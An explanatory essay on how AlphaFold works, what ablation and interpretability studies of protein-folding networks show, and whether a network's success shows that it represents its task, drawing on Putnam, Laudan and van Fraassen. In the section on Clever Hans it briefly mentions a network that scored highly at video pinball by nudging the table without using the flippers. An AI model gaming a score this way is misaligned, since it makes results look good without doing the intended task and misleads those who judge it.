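A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, of 20 types that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work at Google DeepMind, says in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026) that finding one shape by experiment typically takes a year and costs about $100,000. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests prediction methods on shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. Jumper, Evans and colleagues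 (2021) point out that this makes it a blind test. CASP's GDT score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many residues a method puts close to their true positions. The best methods had reached the mid-60s by 2018, according to the explainer *AlphaFold*, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score above 90.

### From related sequences to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 starts from the protein's sequence and a multiple sequence alignment, a table of related proteins in which matching positions share a column. Related proteins usually fold alike, and comparing them can show which residues touch. Suppose two touching residues attract each other because they have opposite charges. A mutation that reverses one charge may survive only if a second mutation reverses the other. So positions that change together across many related proteins are likely to be in contact, even if they are far apart along the chain.

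The network keeps two intermediate states. One represents the alignment, and the other, the pair representation, holds a list of numbers for every pair of residues, or 90,000 lists for a protein with 300 residues. The main part of the network, the Evoformer, updates both states in 48 successive blocks. It uses attention, the transformer's way of passing information between positions, alternately along each sequence and across the related sequences. The alignment feeds into the pair representation, which in turn influences which positions exchange information.

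Triangle updates help to make the pairs consistent with one another. If residue 10 is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from residue 50, and residue 50 is 4 Å from residue 90, then residues 10 and 90 can be at most 9 Å apart. In outline, the network updates the pair $(i, j)$ from all the triangles that contain it:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + g\Big(\sum_k a_{ik} \odot b_{jk}\Big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the list for the pair, $a_{ik}$ and $b_{jk}$ are learned functions of the lists for the other two sides, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $g$ is another learned function. The formula makes corrections of this kind easy to learn, but it doesn't force the numbers to behave like distances.

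The structure module turns the pair representation into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid triangle of atoms with its own position and orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, and the module moves them in a few steps using invariant point attention (IPA). IPA generates points in each residue's own frame of reference, and the distances between two residues' points affect how much information those residues exchange.

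AlphaFold 1 kept the bonds intact and turned the chain like a robot arm with hundreds of joints, which took many steps. In AlphaFold 2, Jumper's team let the residues move freely as a "residue gas", so the chain can break while the structure is being refined. The network learned from the data how far apart neighbouring residues sit.

Finally, recycling feeds the result back in and runs the network again. Figurnov, another of AlphaFold's developers, counts 192 blocks in total, because 48 blocks are run four times. Jumper's reason for recycling is that hard proteins seemed to need more layers, and reusing the existing ones took no extra memory.

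### What DeepMind credited

In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper said that the team's first goal after AlphaFold 1 was to build physics into the network, and that they deliberately set evolutionary data aside. In October 2018, they gave the resulting structure module the distances that AlphaFold 1 had predicted, and it scored about 2 GDT points below AlphaFold 1. They then started again on the evolutionary data, using attention that alternated between single sequences and comparisons across them. This worked better almost immediately, and Jumper attributed the improvement to the network's operations now matching the scientific problem. When he discussed which parts mattered, he answered "All of it" and listed nine more ideas that he had no time to describe.

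An experiment he described to Machine Learning Street Talk gives this explanation some support. For a time, the network processed residue pairs with both attention and convolutions. A convolution combines each entry in a grid with its neighbours, and many image-recognition networks use it. When someone removed the convolutions without replacing them, accuracy on held-out proteins improved. Convolutions may have been a hindrance because neighbouring entries in a table of residue pairs are not necessarily the most relevant to each other.

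More data do not seem to explain AlphaFold 2's gain over AlphaFold 1. Jumper says that both systems used exactly the same data. He presumably means the same experimental structures, since his lecture lists additional sequence data among the improvements. He also cites an outside experiment in which AlphaFold 2, retrained on 1% of the structures, still beat AlphaFold 1, and he concludes that the new ideas were equivalent to a hundredfold increase in data. But he says the reduced set had about 15,000 of the 150,000 structures, which is 10%, so it is unclear whether the factor is ten or a hundred.

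Other designs may reach similar accuracy. Latent Space, a podcast, reported in 2026 that plain transformers trained on large and varied data had beaten AlphaFold 3 on some of the hardest protein problems. The podcast was working with the transformers' developers on the release, so its report isn't independent. If the result holds, AlphaFold's specialised parts explain how it did so well with the data it had, but they aren't necessary for similar accuracy.

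### Was rotational symmetry decisive?

Turning a protein around changes all its coordinates but leaves its shape the same. A function $h$ that takes in a structure and returns corrections to it is equivariant if turning the input by any rotation $R$ turns the output in the same way:

$$h(Rx) = R\,h(x)$$

An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network has it built in.

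DeepMind presented an outline of AlphaFold 2 at CASP months before publishing the paper. On 17 December, Dauparas and Fuchs (2020) wrote in *AlphaFold 2 & Equivariance* that an equivariant structure module had likely contributed to its success. They said they were speculating about the design and were biased because they had published a network of this type themselves. They also wrote that most of the information for predicting a structure comes from changes that occur together in related sequences. According to Jumper, others were less careful, and people came to call AlphaFold 2 "the great victory of equivariance".

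He had expected the ablations in the 2021 paper to end such talk. In the interview, he recalled these approximate figures from memory:

| Comparison | Difference in GDT points |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 against AlphaFold 1 | +30 |
| AlphaFold 2 without invariant point attention | −2 to −2.5 |
| With pairwise correlations instead of the raw alignment | −1 to −2 |
| Without invariant point attention or recycling | −12 to −15 |

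The second row is strong evidence against giving symmetry most of the credit. But removing IPA doesn't remove rotational symmetry from the system. Jumper thinks that one of the early breakthroughs was the loss function, frame aligned point error (FAPE). In simplified form, it is

$$\mathrm{FAPE} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big\lVert T_i^{-1}x_j - \hat{T}_i^{-1}\hat{x}_j \big\rVert$$

where $x_j$ is the predicted position of residue $j$, $T_i^{-1}$ converts it into the position as seen from residue $i$, $N$ is the number of residues, and the hats mark the true structure. If the whole predicted protein turns, every residue's frame turns with it and the loss stays the same. Distances between residues don't depend on orientation either. The ablation therefore measures what one symmetrical component adds to a system that also takes account of symmetry elsewhere.

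The last row shows that IPA's contribution depends on what else is in the network, so 2.5 out of 30 is not its share of the gain either. For instance, if removing recycling alone lowered the score by 3 points, removing IPA as well would lower it by another 9 to 12. Jumper says that almost all the single ablations had small effects. He suggests that the team had solved most problems in two ways, so that one solution could compensate for the loss of the other. Even without IPA and recycling, however, AlphaFold 2 kept at least half of its lead over AlphaFold 1, which is strong evidence against the claim that equivariance was decisive.

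These results influenced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind drugs and other molecules. Jumper says the team concluded from the ablations that equivariance wasn't very important. They had also converted AlphaFold 2's intermediate states into structures, layer by layer, and found that after the first few layers the network mostly refined geometry and made little use of evolutionary information. They therefore kept only a few Evoformer layers and replaced the rest with a simpler block, the Pairformer, and performance improved. This supports their account better than the converted structures alone, because they used the account to predict which computation they could remove and then removed it.

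AlphaFold 3 produces its coordinates by diffusion, which starts from noisy positions and removes the noise in steps. Jumper also warns against crediting diffusion for the model's accuracy. He thinks the first diffusion step and the large network that runs before it determine the overall structure, and the remaining steps fill in details.

### Inside related models

Jumper's team examined AlphaFold's intermediate states mainly by turning them into pictures. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) intervened on such states in related models, not in AlphaFold itself. The closest of these models is OpenFold, a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. Boltz-1 follows the design of AlphaFold 3, and ESMFold replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences.

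They swapped states between proteins that contained a helix, where the chain coils, and proteins that contained a hairpin, where two strands lie side by side, joined by a short turn. Replacing both the sequence states and the pair states for that stretch in all 48 blocks made the donor's motif appear in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. To find out when each state mattered, they took the successful cases and replaced only one kind of state in one block:

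- Sequence states had the most effect in the first block, where they transferred the motif about 40% of the time, and little after the eighth.
- Pair states became effective only around block 25 and peaked near block 35 in ESMFold and OpenFold, with a success rate of about 22% in ESMFold.

These rates leave out the 60% of cases in which the full swap had failed. If those cases counted as failures, even the best single-block swap would succeed in only about one case in six. But the timing was similar in all three models, and a further test explains it. When Lu and colleagues blocked the route from the sequence states to the pair states in the early blocks, the swaps produced almost no hairpins. Early blocks evidently pass information about the sequence to the pair states, where later blocks process it.

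Part of that information is electric charge. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the sequence states that separates positive from negative residues. When they shifted the states of two neighbouring helices in opposite directions along it, hairpins formed in all three models. When they gave both strands of existing hairpins in ESMFold the same charge, the strands moved about 10 Å further apart.

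In the late blocks, linear probes could read the distance between two residues from the pair states with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. This is expected in a design like AlphaFold 2's, whose developers trained the pair representation to predict distances. Such training doesn't guarantee that later computation uses the labelled content, as we saw with the concept bottleneck models, so Lu and colleagues tested this as well. Multiplying the pair states by a larger or smaller factor before the structure module made the whole predicted protein expand or shrink, and shifting them towards a distance of 5.5 Å brought strands together into hairpins. These results show that the models use the distances, at least for motifs of 12 to 25 residues. However, the shift was very large (20 standard deviations), the altered structures had low confidence scores, and some interventions produced colliding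 atoms or broken chains.

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study ESMFold. A language model named each feature from the residues or pairs that activated it. It classed 91% of the features in the pair states as geometric, compared with 57% in the states for single residues. The researchers then tested what the features add to the final layer of the protein language model that supplies ESMFold's input. The scores below range from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

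| Property | Language model alone | With ESMFold's features |
|---|---|---|
| Two residues touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Two strands run the same way or opposite ways | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Residue belongs to an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Residue lies buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

Relations between residues became much easier to decode, while properties of single residues were about as easy to decode as before. This supports the view that ESMFold computes geometry in its pair states. However, the gain for contacts may be partly due to the form of the baseline, because the final layer describes residues one at a time and other studies have found contact information in protein language models.

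They also traced which features influence which, and report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of these links. This is weaker evidence that the model follows biochemistry, because it is easy to find a biochemical reason for many pairs of features. For example, they count a link from the feature "leucine" to one for distant residues about 12 Å apart as supported because leucine tends to be buried and buried residues meet. The 73% needs to be compared with the figure for randomly chosen pairs. One rejected link, from a helix contact to valine, might even make sense as evidence against valine, which disfavours helices.

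### Did the models learn physics?

A network can use charge and distance without having learned the forces that fold a protein. Chemistry World describes the sceptical view that AlphaFold sidestepped the folding problem by learning correlations between sequences and shapes. AlphaFold does not follow the path by which a real chain folds. Its structure module starts with all the residues at one point and lets the chain come apart on the way, which no real protein does. The order of the network's blocks is also a poor guide to the order of real folding. Lu and colleagues see a resemblance between the two stages they describe and those proposed for real hairpins, in which interactions between distant residues come early. But Jumper says AlphaFold 2 works out local details first and large-scale structure last.

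James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that AlphaFold has nevertheless learned something about the physics. A protein's energy landscape assigns an energy to every shape its chain could take, and a real protein tends to settle into a shape with very low energy. They proposed that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function but can search only locally, as Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani explain in *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*. Under this proposal, the alignment gives AlphaFold a starting point near the right shape, and the learned function guides the search from there.

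To test this, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold candidate structures for a protein but no evolutionary information. The candidates varied in quality, and AlphaFold's confidence scores ranked them accurately. Some came from a collection built with Rosetta, a program that calculates energies explicitly from intermolecular forces and other physical effects. AlphaFold can therefore assess how well a structure fits a sequence without information about related proteins. This is evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that AlphaFold only extracts contacts from the alignment.

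The experiment doesn't show what the ranking is based on. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 140,000 known structures, and a network that had learned what real proteins usually look like could also rank the candidates well. Chemistry World notes that "energy" here means some function that AlphaFold optimises, which need not be the protein's physical free energy. Nourmohammad and colleagues, who consider the hypothesis likely correct, infer too quickly from a good ranking that AlphaFold has learned physical interactions.

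The charge experiments leave the same ambiguity. Opposite charges often face each other across natural hairpins, so a model that had learned only this pattern would also predict hairpins for sequences with opposite charges. Researchers can better separate the explanations by altering a protein so that its chemistry no longer fits its family. Suppose a protein holds a drug in a pocket, and a researcher replaces the residues that attract the drug with ones that repel it or fill the pocket. A model that had learned the forces should stop placing the drug there, while one that had learned where drugs sit in proteins of that family might still place it there. High accuracy on natural proteins isn't enough to tell which the model learned, because familiar pockets nearly always have the right chemistry in nature.

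### Knowledge without a known principle

Whatever AlphaFold has learned, biologists use its predictions, often without first checking them by experiment. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues that this practice forces us to give up one of three plausible claims:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. An unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows in the right way from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
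3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it and no human has any way of accessing it.

If the predictions are knowledge, then by the second claim the principles behind them must be known. Zakharova takes these principles to be whatever AlphaFold has learned about folding. Nobody can access them, so by the third claim they are not knowledge, and the three claims conflict.

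Zakharova keeps the first claim because scientists rely on the predictions as they do on other knowledge, so calling them "quasi-knowledge" would make no real difference. She adds that AlphaFold may in effect run many simulated experiments inside the network. That comparison is unconvincing because recycling reprocesses the same information without adding new measurements.

She defends the second claim by pointing out that a good track record isn't enough for knowledge. You may know that only one lottery ticket in a million wins, but that doesn't mean you know yours will lose. She therefore rejects the third claim. Drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, she treats scientific knowledge as belonging to science as a whole. On this view, a result counts as knowledge even if no individual understands it, as long as it can be stated as a claim, science has reliable ways of filtering out errors,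 and the result feeds into further work.

One objection compares AlphaFold to people who can sort male from female chicks without being able to say how. A scientific paper would be unlikely to rely on such a person without explaining what made them reliable. Zakharova replies that AlphaFold, unlike a lone expert, is part of a system that trains it on scientific data, checks its results and builds on them. This is a good reason to trust the predictions, but it less clearly shows that a hidden principle of folding counts as knowledge, because the checks apply to the predicted structures. Zakharova also assumes for the sake of argument that AlphaFold contains such a general principle, and the dispute over physics shows that this is a large assumption.

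The best reply is to deny that AlphaFold is strongly opaque. Zakharova distinguishes strong opacity from weak opacity, where knowledge is difficult but possible to access, and only strong opacity conflicts with her third claim. People may be able to state what AlphaFold learned, even though nobody has yet. Lu and colleagues identified charge and distance in OpenFold's states and changed its predictions by altering them. Biologists already knew two of the generalisations that support AlphaFold's predictions, that related proteins fold alike and that residues which change together often touch. Zakharova could answer that a few readable quantities fall well short of a theory of folding, and so far they do. But her argument against the third claim depends on a principle that people cannot access, and the experiments on OpenFold suggest that people can access at least part of what such models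 learn.

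## Does success show that a network represents the structure of its task?

Many people find it hard to believe that AlphaFold could be so accurate without having learned something true about proteins. In an older debate about scientific theories, Hilary Putnam used similar reasoning in 1975 to defend scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. He argued that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. If electrons did not exist, it would be an astonishing coincidence that engineers who assume they do keep building working radios.

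Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason about networks in a similar way. The world follows regular patterns, training data inherit those patterns, and a network generalises (does well on new data) to the extent that it has learned or approximated them. They define structure as compressibility. The positions of a swinging pendulum have structure because an equation and the starting conditions can replace a table of thousands of measurements. Put in Putnam's form, the argument for networks is:

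1. The network is accurate on many inputs that were absent from its training data.
2. If its intermediate states reflected none of the task's structure, this accuracy would be an extraordinary coincidence.
3. If they do reflect that structure, the accuracy is what one would expect.
4. So they probably do reflect it.

The first premise has to mention new inputs because a network can't get those right just by memorising its training examples. Luck is also an implausible explanation, since the chance of guessing all of 100 yes-or-no answers correctly is less than one in $10^{30}$.

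A network can learn a different regularity that happens to give the same answers, which weakens the second premise. Bench-Capon's networks scored about 99% on new benefit claims while largely ignoring age and distance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that networks may memorise some answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb. The premise also requires that nothing else could explain the accuracy. Bas van Fraassen disputed the equivalent claim about scientific theories by pointing out that unsuccessful theories don't survive.

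In *Hume's Problem* (2000), Colin Howson raised a statistical objection to Putnam's argument, which also applies to networks. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 networks represent the structure of their task, and all 10 pass a test. If 5% of the other 990 also pass, that adds about 50 networks, so a network that passes has only a one in six chance of representing the structure. To use Putnam's argument, we need some idea of how common each kind of network is, and we can't get that from a test score.

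Representation also has strict requirements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and patching in a state that carries the wrong information can make the network treat one input as if it were another. A high score does not show whether a particular state meets any of these requirements.

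### Successful theories that were false

Larry Laudan answered the realists in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) by listing once-successful theories that scientists now reject. They include the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory of heat and the theory that light waves travel through a medium called the ether. If so many false theories succeeded, success isn't a reliable sign of truth.

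The caloric theory, which treated heat as an invisible fluid, is a good example because it contributed to a precise result. Newton's formula for the speed of sound, the square root of the air's pressure $P$ divided by its density $\rho$, gives about 280 metres per second at 0 °C. The real speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who accepted caloric, realised that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, which makes the air stiffer. His corrected formula is

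$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma P}{\rho}}$$

where $\gamma$ is about 1.4 for air, and it gives the right speed.

Realists replied that Laudan had judged theories as wholes. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Philip Kitcher distinguished working posits, the assumptions that scientists use to reach their successful predictions, from idle ones. Stathis Psillos made a similar distinction for caloric in *Scientific Realism* (1999). Laplace needed to assume that the heat stays in the compressed air, but not that heat is a fluid. On this view, called selective realism, his success supports only the first assumption. Critics such as Kyle Stanford object that it is easy to say which posits were idle once later science has discarded them. Maxwell thought the ether was among the best-supported ideas in physics.

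Posits in a developers' account can also be working or idle, and researchers can find out which by experiment instead of waiting for hindsight. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, repeated corrections during training accounted for much of the performance, while the division into a planner and a worker contributed very little.

Developers' accounts differ from scientific theories in one important way, however. Physicists derived predictions from the caloric theory, so the success of those predictions could support its assumptions, but nobody derives a network's answers from the developers' account. AlphaFold would predict the same shapes if its developers had never published an explanation. Its accuracy is therefore evidence about the network, and the account gains support only by correctly predicting something about the network, such as the effect of removing a part. Jumper's team passed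 a test of this kind when they designed AlphaFold 3. They had concluded that AlphaFold 2 made little use of evolutionary data after its first few layers, and the new model did better with simpler blocks in place of the later ones.

### Same answers, different hidden states

There is a mathematical limit to what a network's answers can reveal about its states. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no activation functions:

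$$h = W_1 x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 h$$

where $x$ is the input, $h$ the hidden state, $\hat{y}$ the output, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, and replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The hidden state changes from $h$ to $Qh$, but the output stays the same because $Q^{-1}$ undoes $Q$.

Suppose a network has to label a cat, coded as (1, 0), as an animal, and a bus, coded as (0, 1), as a vehicle, with the same two codes as outputs. In the plainest solution, neither matrix changes anything, and the hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles to each other. A second solution sets $W_1 = Q$ and $W_2 = Q^{-1}$, with

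$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cat's hidden state is still (1, 0), but the bus's is now (0.9, 0.1), which points in almost the same direction. The output for the bus is nevertheless correct:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

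Someone comparing hidden states would conclude that cats and buses are unrelated in the first network and nearly identical in the second. Yet the two networks give the same output for every possible input, so they would score the same even on an out-of-distribution test.

Braun and colleagues describe the arrangement of hidden states by a table of dot products, one for each pair of inputs. The entry for cat and bus is 0 in the first network and 0.9 in the second. For networks that fit the training data as well as possible, and whose hidden layer isn't a bottleneck, they proved that the data fix this table in two cases:

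- the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights is as small as possible;
- the sum of all the squared weights is as small as possible.

Even then, the hidden states can rotate or reflect together without changing their dot products. The two cases can also give different tables unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable.

Good performance on new data doesn't force a network into either case, and neither does tolerance of noise in the inputs. Tolerance of noise in the weights does. If every weight in the cat-and-bus network receives a little random noise, the expected damage is proportional to

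$$\lVert H \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$$

where $H$ contains the two hidden states and each term is a sum of squares. This comes to 2 + 2 = 4 for the plain solution and 1.82 + 182 = 183.82 for the distorted one, so the same noise does about 46 times as much damage.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a network with activation functions and 1,024 hidden nodes that recognises handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images so that a plot of them showed two elephants. The network's labels for the entire training set did not change.

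However, they had to construct these odd solutions deliberately. Before they intervened, ordinary training from small weights had produced hidden states that reflected the digit classes. Developers also commonly penalise large weights, which favours the second of the two cases above. So success doesn't guarantee that the hidden states are arranged to fit the task, but training may often arrange them that way anyway. Success does imply that the states contain the information the answers require. Even in the distorted network, a linear probe could still tell the cat from the bus.

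### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They chose parents from sets of 15, and a program randomly altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues trained the other network by gradient descent to copy the finished skull, using the same layers and activation functions but starting from new random weights.

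Every node has a value for each pixel, so a researcher can display its activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Similar changes to the copy nearly always distort the skull incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation, meaning that it splits a single regularity into disconnected pieces that interfere with other functions.

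To check whether the copy contained tidy features spread across several nodes, they examined combinations of nodes and changed the weights in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, while the evolved skull kept changing in meaningful ways.

This is good evidence that identical outputs can have very different causes, but it is a poor counterexample to the no-miracles argument, because the copy was never tested on new data. It was trained on every pixel, so it could succeed by memorising the picture. A better test would be to leave out part of one side of the skull during training and see whether the network could fill it in.

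Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models also have fractured representations. They report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They acknowledge that larger models make such errors less often, but say the representations may still be fractured. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence from the newer models' internal representations.

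The theorem about noisy weights suggests why the evolved network might be tidier. Its ancestors went through many random changes, and visitors were unlikely to choose pictures that those changes had ruined. Gradient descent towards a single fixed picture doesn't favour networks that withstand random changes. This explanation is still a guess, because the theorem only covers linear networks.

### Orbits without Newton's law

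Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network that did succeed on new data. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new paths accurately. Then they trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. If the network had been predicting orbits using Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should have needed few examples to get the forces right. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fit them differed from Newton's law and varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

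A simple case shows how accurate prediction can do without a force. If a planet circles the origin at a steady speed and turns through an angle $\theta$ between observations, its positions obey

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\theta)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$$

A network could work out $\theta$ from earlier positions. The formula contains no masses or forces, and it would be just as accurate for a circular orbit if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance. Elliptical orbits need a more complicated rule, but Kepler described them accurately decades before Newton explained them.

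The experiment tests how readily the network applies what it has learned to a new task, so it doesn't prove that the network has no representation of force. A few examples might not be enough to reveal a quantity that the network represents in an awkward form. Still, anyone who infers from accurate orbits that the network has learned Newton's law has to explain why it could not use that law. Vafa and colleagues also found signs that networks trained on moves in the board game Othello group together different positions that allow the same next moves. Telling such positions apart helps little when a network only has to predict legal moves.

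### Symbols in ordinary networks

In August 2026, the no-miracles argument gained some support. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how networks that store everything as lists of numbers can keep track of order. Simply adding the lists for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would give the same total for "dogs chase cats". They proposed that networks pair each item, the filler, with its position, the role:

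$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $E$ is the intermediate state, $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the lists for a filler and its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. $W$ stretches and rotates the result, and $b$ shifts it. In the simplest case, the letters A, B and C are represented by 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" by (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then "CA" is (3, 1) and "AC" is (1, 3).

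McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's states, replaced the states with the formula's output, and ran the rest of the network. The behaviour changed little or not at all in three types of small network trained on lists and in seven language models. They then edited the states for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for pairings of word and role left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as a subject.

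These are much better grounds than accuracy alone, because the researchers changed the states and checked the effects. The formula is also far more restrictive than the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues used to match almost any algorithm to a network, and the new pairings count against a memorised fit. The formula describes how a network records which item is where, but not how later layers use that record, for instance to reverse a list.

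Part of the finding follows from success alone. In one experiment, the first half of a small network read a list of letters and passed a single state to the second half, which wrote the list in reverse. With 26 letters there are 17,576 lists of three, and each has a different reversal, so a network that gets them all right must produce at least 17,576 different states. This is stronger than a no-miracles argument, because the second half gets information about the list only through that state. But success doesn't show how the states are related to the lists. A network could in principle assign states to lists at random, and the experiments were needed to show that these networks use a systematic code.

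### Do successful networks become alike?

If networks succeed by representing the structure of their task, successful networks should resemble one another. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared image networks by looking for directions in one network's activations that correlate with directions in another's. Networks that generalised were more alike than networks that memorised their training data, and wide networks were more alike than narrow ones. But networks with the same layout and different learning rates fell into distinct groups with different representations.

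How closely networks resemble each other also depends on the measure. This method ignores linear transformations like $Q$, so it would count the two cat-and-bus networks as identical even though their dot products differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks of many kinds are converging on a shared model of reality. The three protein-folding models that Lu and colleagues examined do share a geometry of charge and distance.

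Convergence fits the no-miracles argument, but networks with similar designs and training data could also converge on the same mistake. For example, the welfare benefit networks kept missing the distance condition when researchers repeated the training. Networks can also be equally accurate with different arrangements of hidden states, so Braun and colleagues suggest that shared arrangements may come from pressures such as noise in the weights or a preference for small weights.

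### Real features without a human name

A network might succeed by representing something real other than what its developers named. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) starts from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Similarly, one network achieved superhuman scores at a video pinball game without using the flippers, by nudging the table so that the ball kept crossing a high-scoring switch.

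Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem is the reverse. The network relies on features that hold across large and complex data and are useful for prediction, but people don't recognise them, perhaps because nobody has the concept. Boge says the network develops a functional concept proxy, which plays the causal role of a concept in some tasks but not in others. The orbit network would have such a proxy if it had a substitute for gravity that worked for predicting paths but failed for calculating forces.

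His examples come from physics. A network called SciNet learned to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions. Of the three nodes in its narrowest layer, one tracked the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. Chang and colleagues studied networks that searched simulated particle collisions for a new particle. They reweighted the data so that the networks could no longer use the particle's mass to detect it. In one simulation, the network then did no better than chance. In another, this happened only after they also removed a variable related to the angles at which particles scattered.

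These networks evidently relied on real quantities that nobody had given them directly. But none of them is an Actually Smart Hans, because physicists already had the concepts and knew what to look for. The researchers could match a node to damping only because they thought to plot it against damping. Boge argues that the problem is likely to arise because networks readily use features that people overlook.

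Even without a confirmed case, the possibility shows that the no-miracles argument doesn't establish a developers' account. The argument supports only the claim that a network reflects some structure of its task, so a developer who attributes the success to damping needs evidence about damping in particular. Critics have to be careful too, because a network that fails every test for the expected concepts may have found a shortcut or something better. Out-of-distribution tests can help tell which. The pinball strategy would probably fail on a real machine, which tilts after a few hard shoves, whereas a feature that belongs to the task itself should keep working.

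### What different successes support

An overall score is a mixture of evidence, and its value depends on which explanations the test cases could have ruled out.

| The network succeeds | This supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| on its training examples | that it can produce those answers | whether it has learned any regularity |
| on new examples from the same source | that it has learned a regularity of that source | whether the regularity belongs to the task or only to the data |
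| on examples where a suspected shortcut fails | that it doesn't depend on that shortcut | whether it depends on another one |
| when all information has to pass through one state | that the state carries what the answers require | how the state encodes it |
| despite noise in its weights | that its hidden states fit the task (proved only for two-layer linear networks) | whether the same holds in larger networks |
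| on a related task after little extra training | that it has learned something useful for both tasks | whether this is the quantity the developers named |

Developers usually report the second kind of success but claim that a particular state represents a particular quantity and that the network uses it. That claim would need stronger evidence than any row provides. Suppose a later version of the orbit network gave the right forces after a few examples. To show that it predicts orbits by using force, researchers would still have to find the state that represents the force, double it, and check that the predicted path bends as it would under twice the force.

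## What can explain success if the intended representations are absent?

Suppose researchers search the orbit network thoroughly and find no state that represents force. The network still predicts orbits, so we must explain its success without appealing to a representation of force. Some possible explanations do not rely on representational content at all, but on how the network came to exist, the many routes by which training could have reached the same result, or the statistics of its test.

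### Survival of the successful

Bas van Fraassen proposed an explanation of this kind for science in *The Scientific Image* (1980), as an alternative to the no-miracles argument. He compared two explanations of why a mouse runs from a cat. One is that the mouse correctly perceives the cat as its enemy. The other, Darwinian explanation is that species that failed to cope with their enemies no longer exist. Scientific theories also compete, and only those that fit the observed regularities survive. We should therefore expect current theories to predict well, whether or not they are true.

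Networks go through similar selection. Gradient descent moves away from weights that give a high loss, developers discard failed runs, and few people publish designs that don't work. Any network we read about has probably survived this selection, so we should expect it to be accurate. Selection also explains why intermediate states can diverge from the developers' account, since a state with the wrong content survives if it leads to the right answers.

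The usual objection to explaining success by selection is that it answers a different question. In *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*, Park separates the question of why we have successful theories from the question of why a particular theory is successful. Selection can answer only the first. A theory survives because it makes true predictions, so its survival can't explain why it makes them. Peter Lipton illustrated the point with a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but we would explain why a particular member has it by something like her genes.

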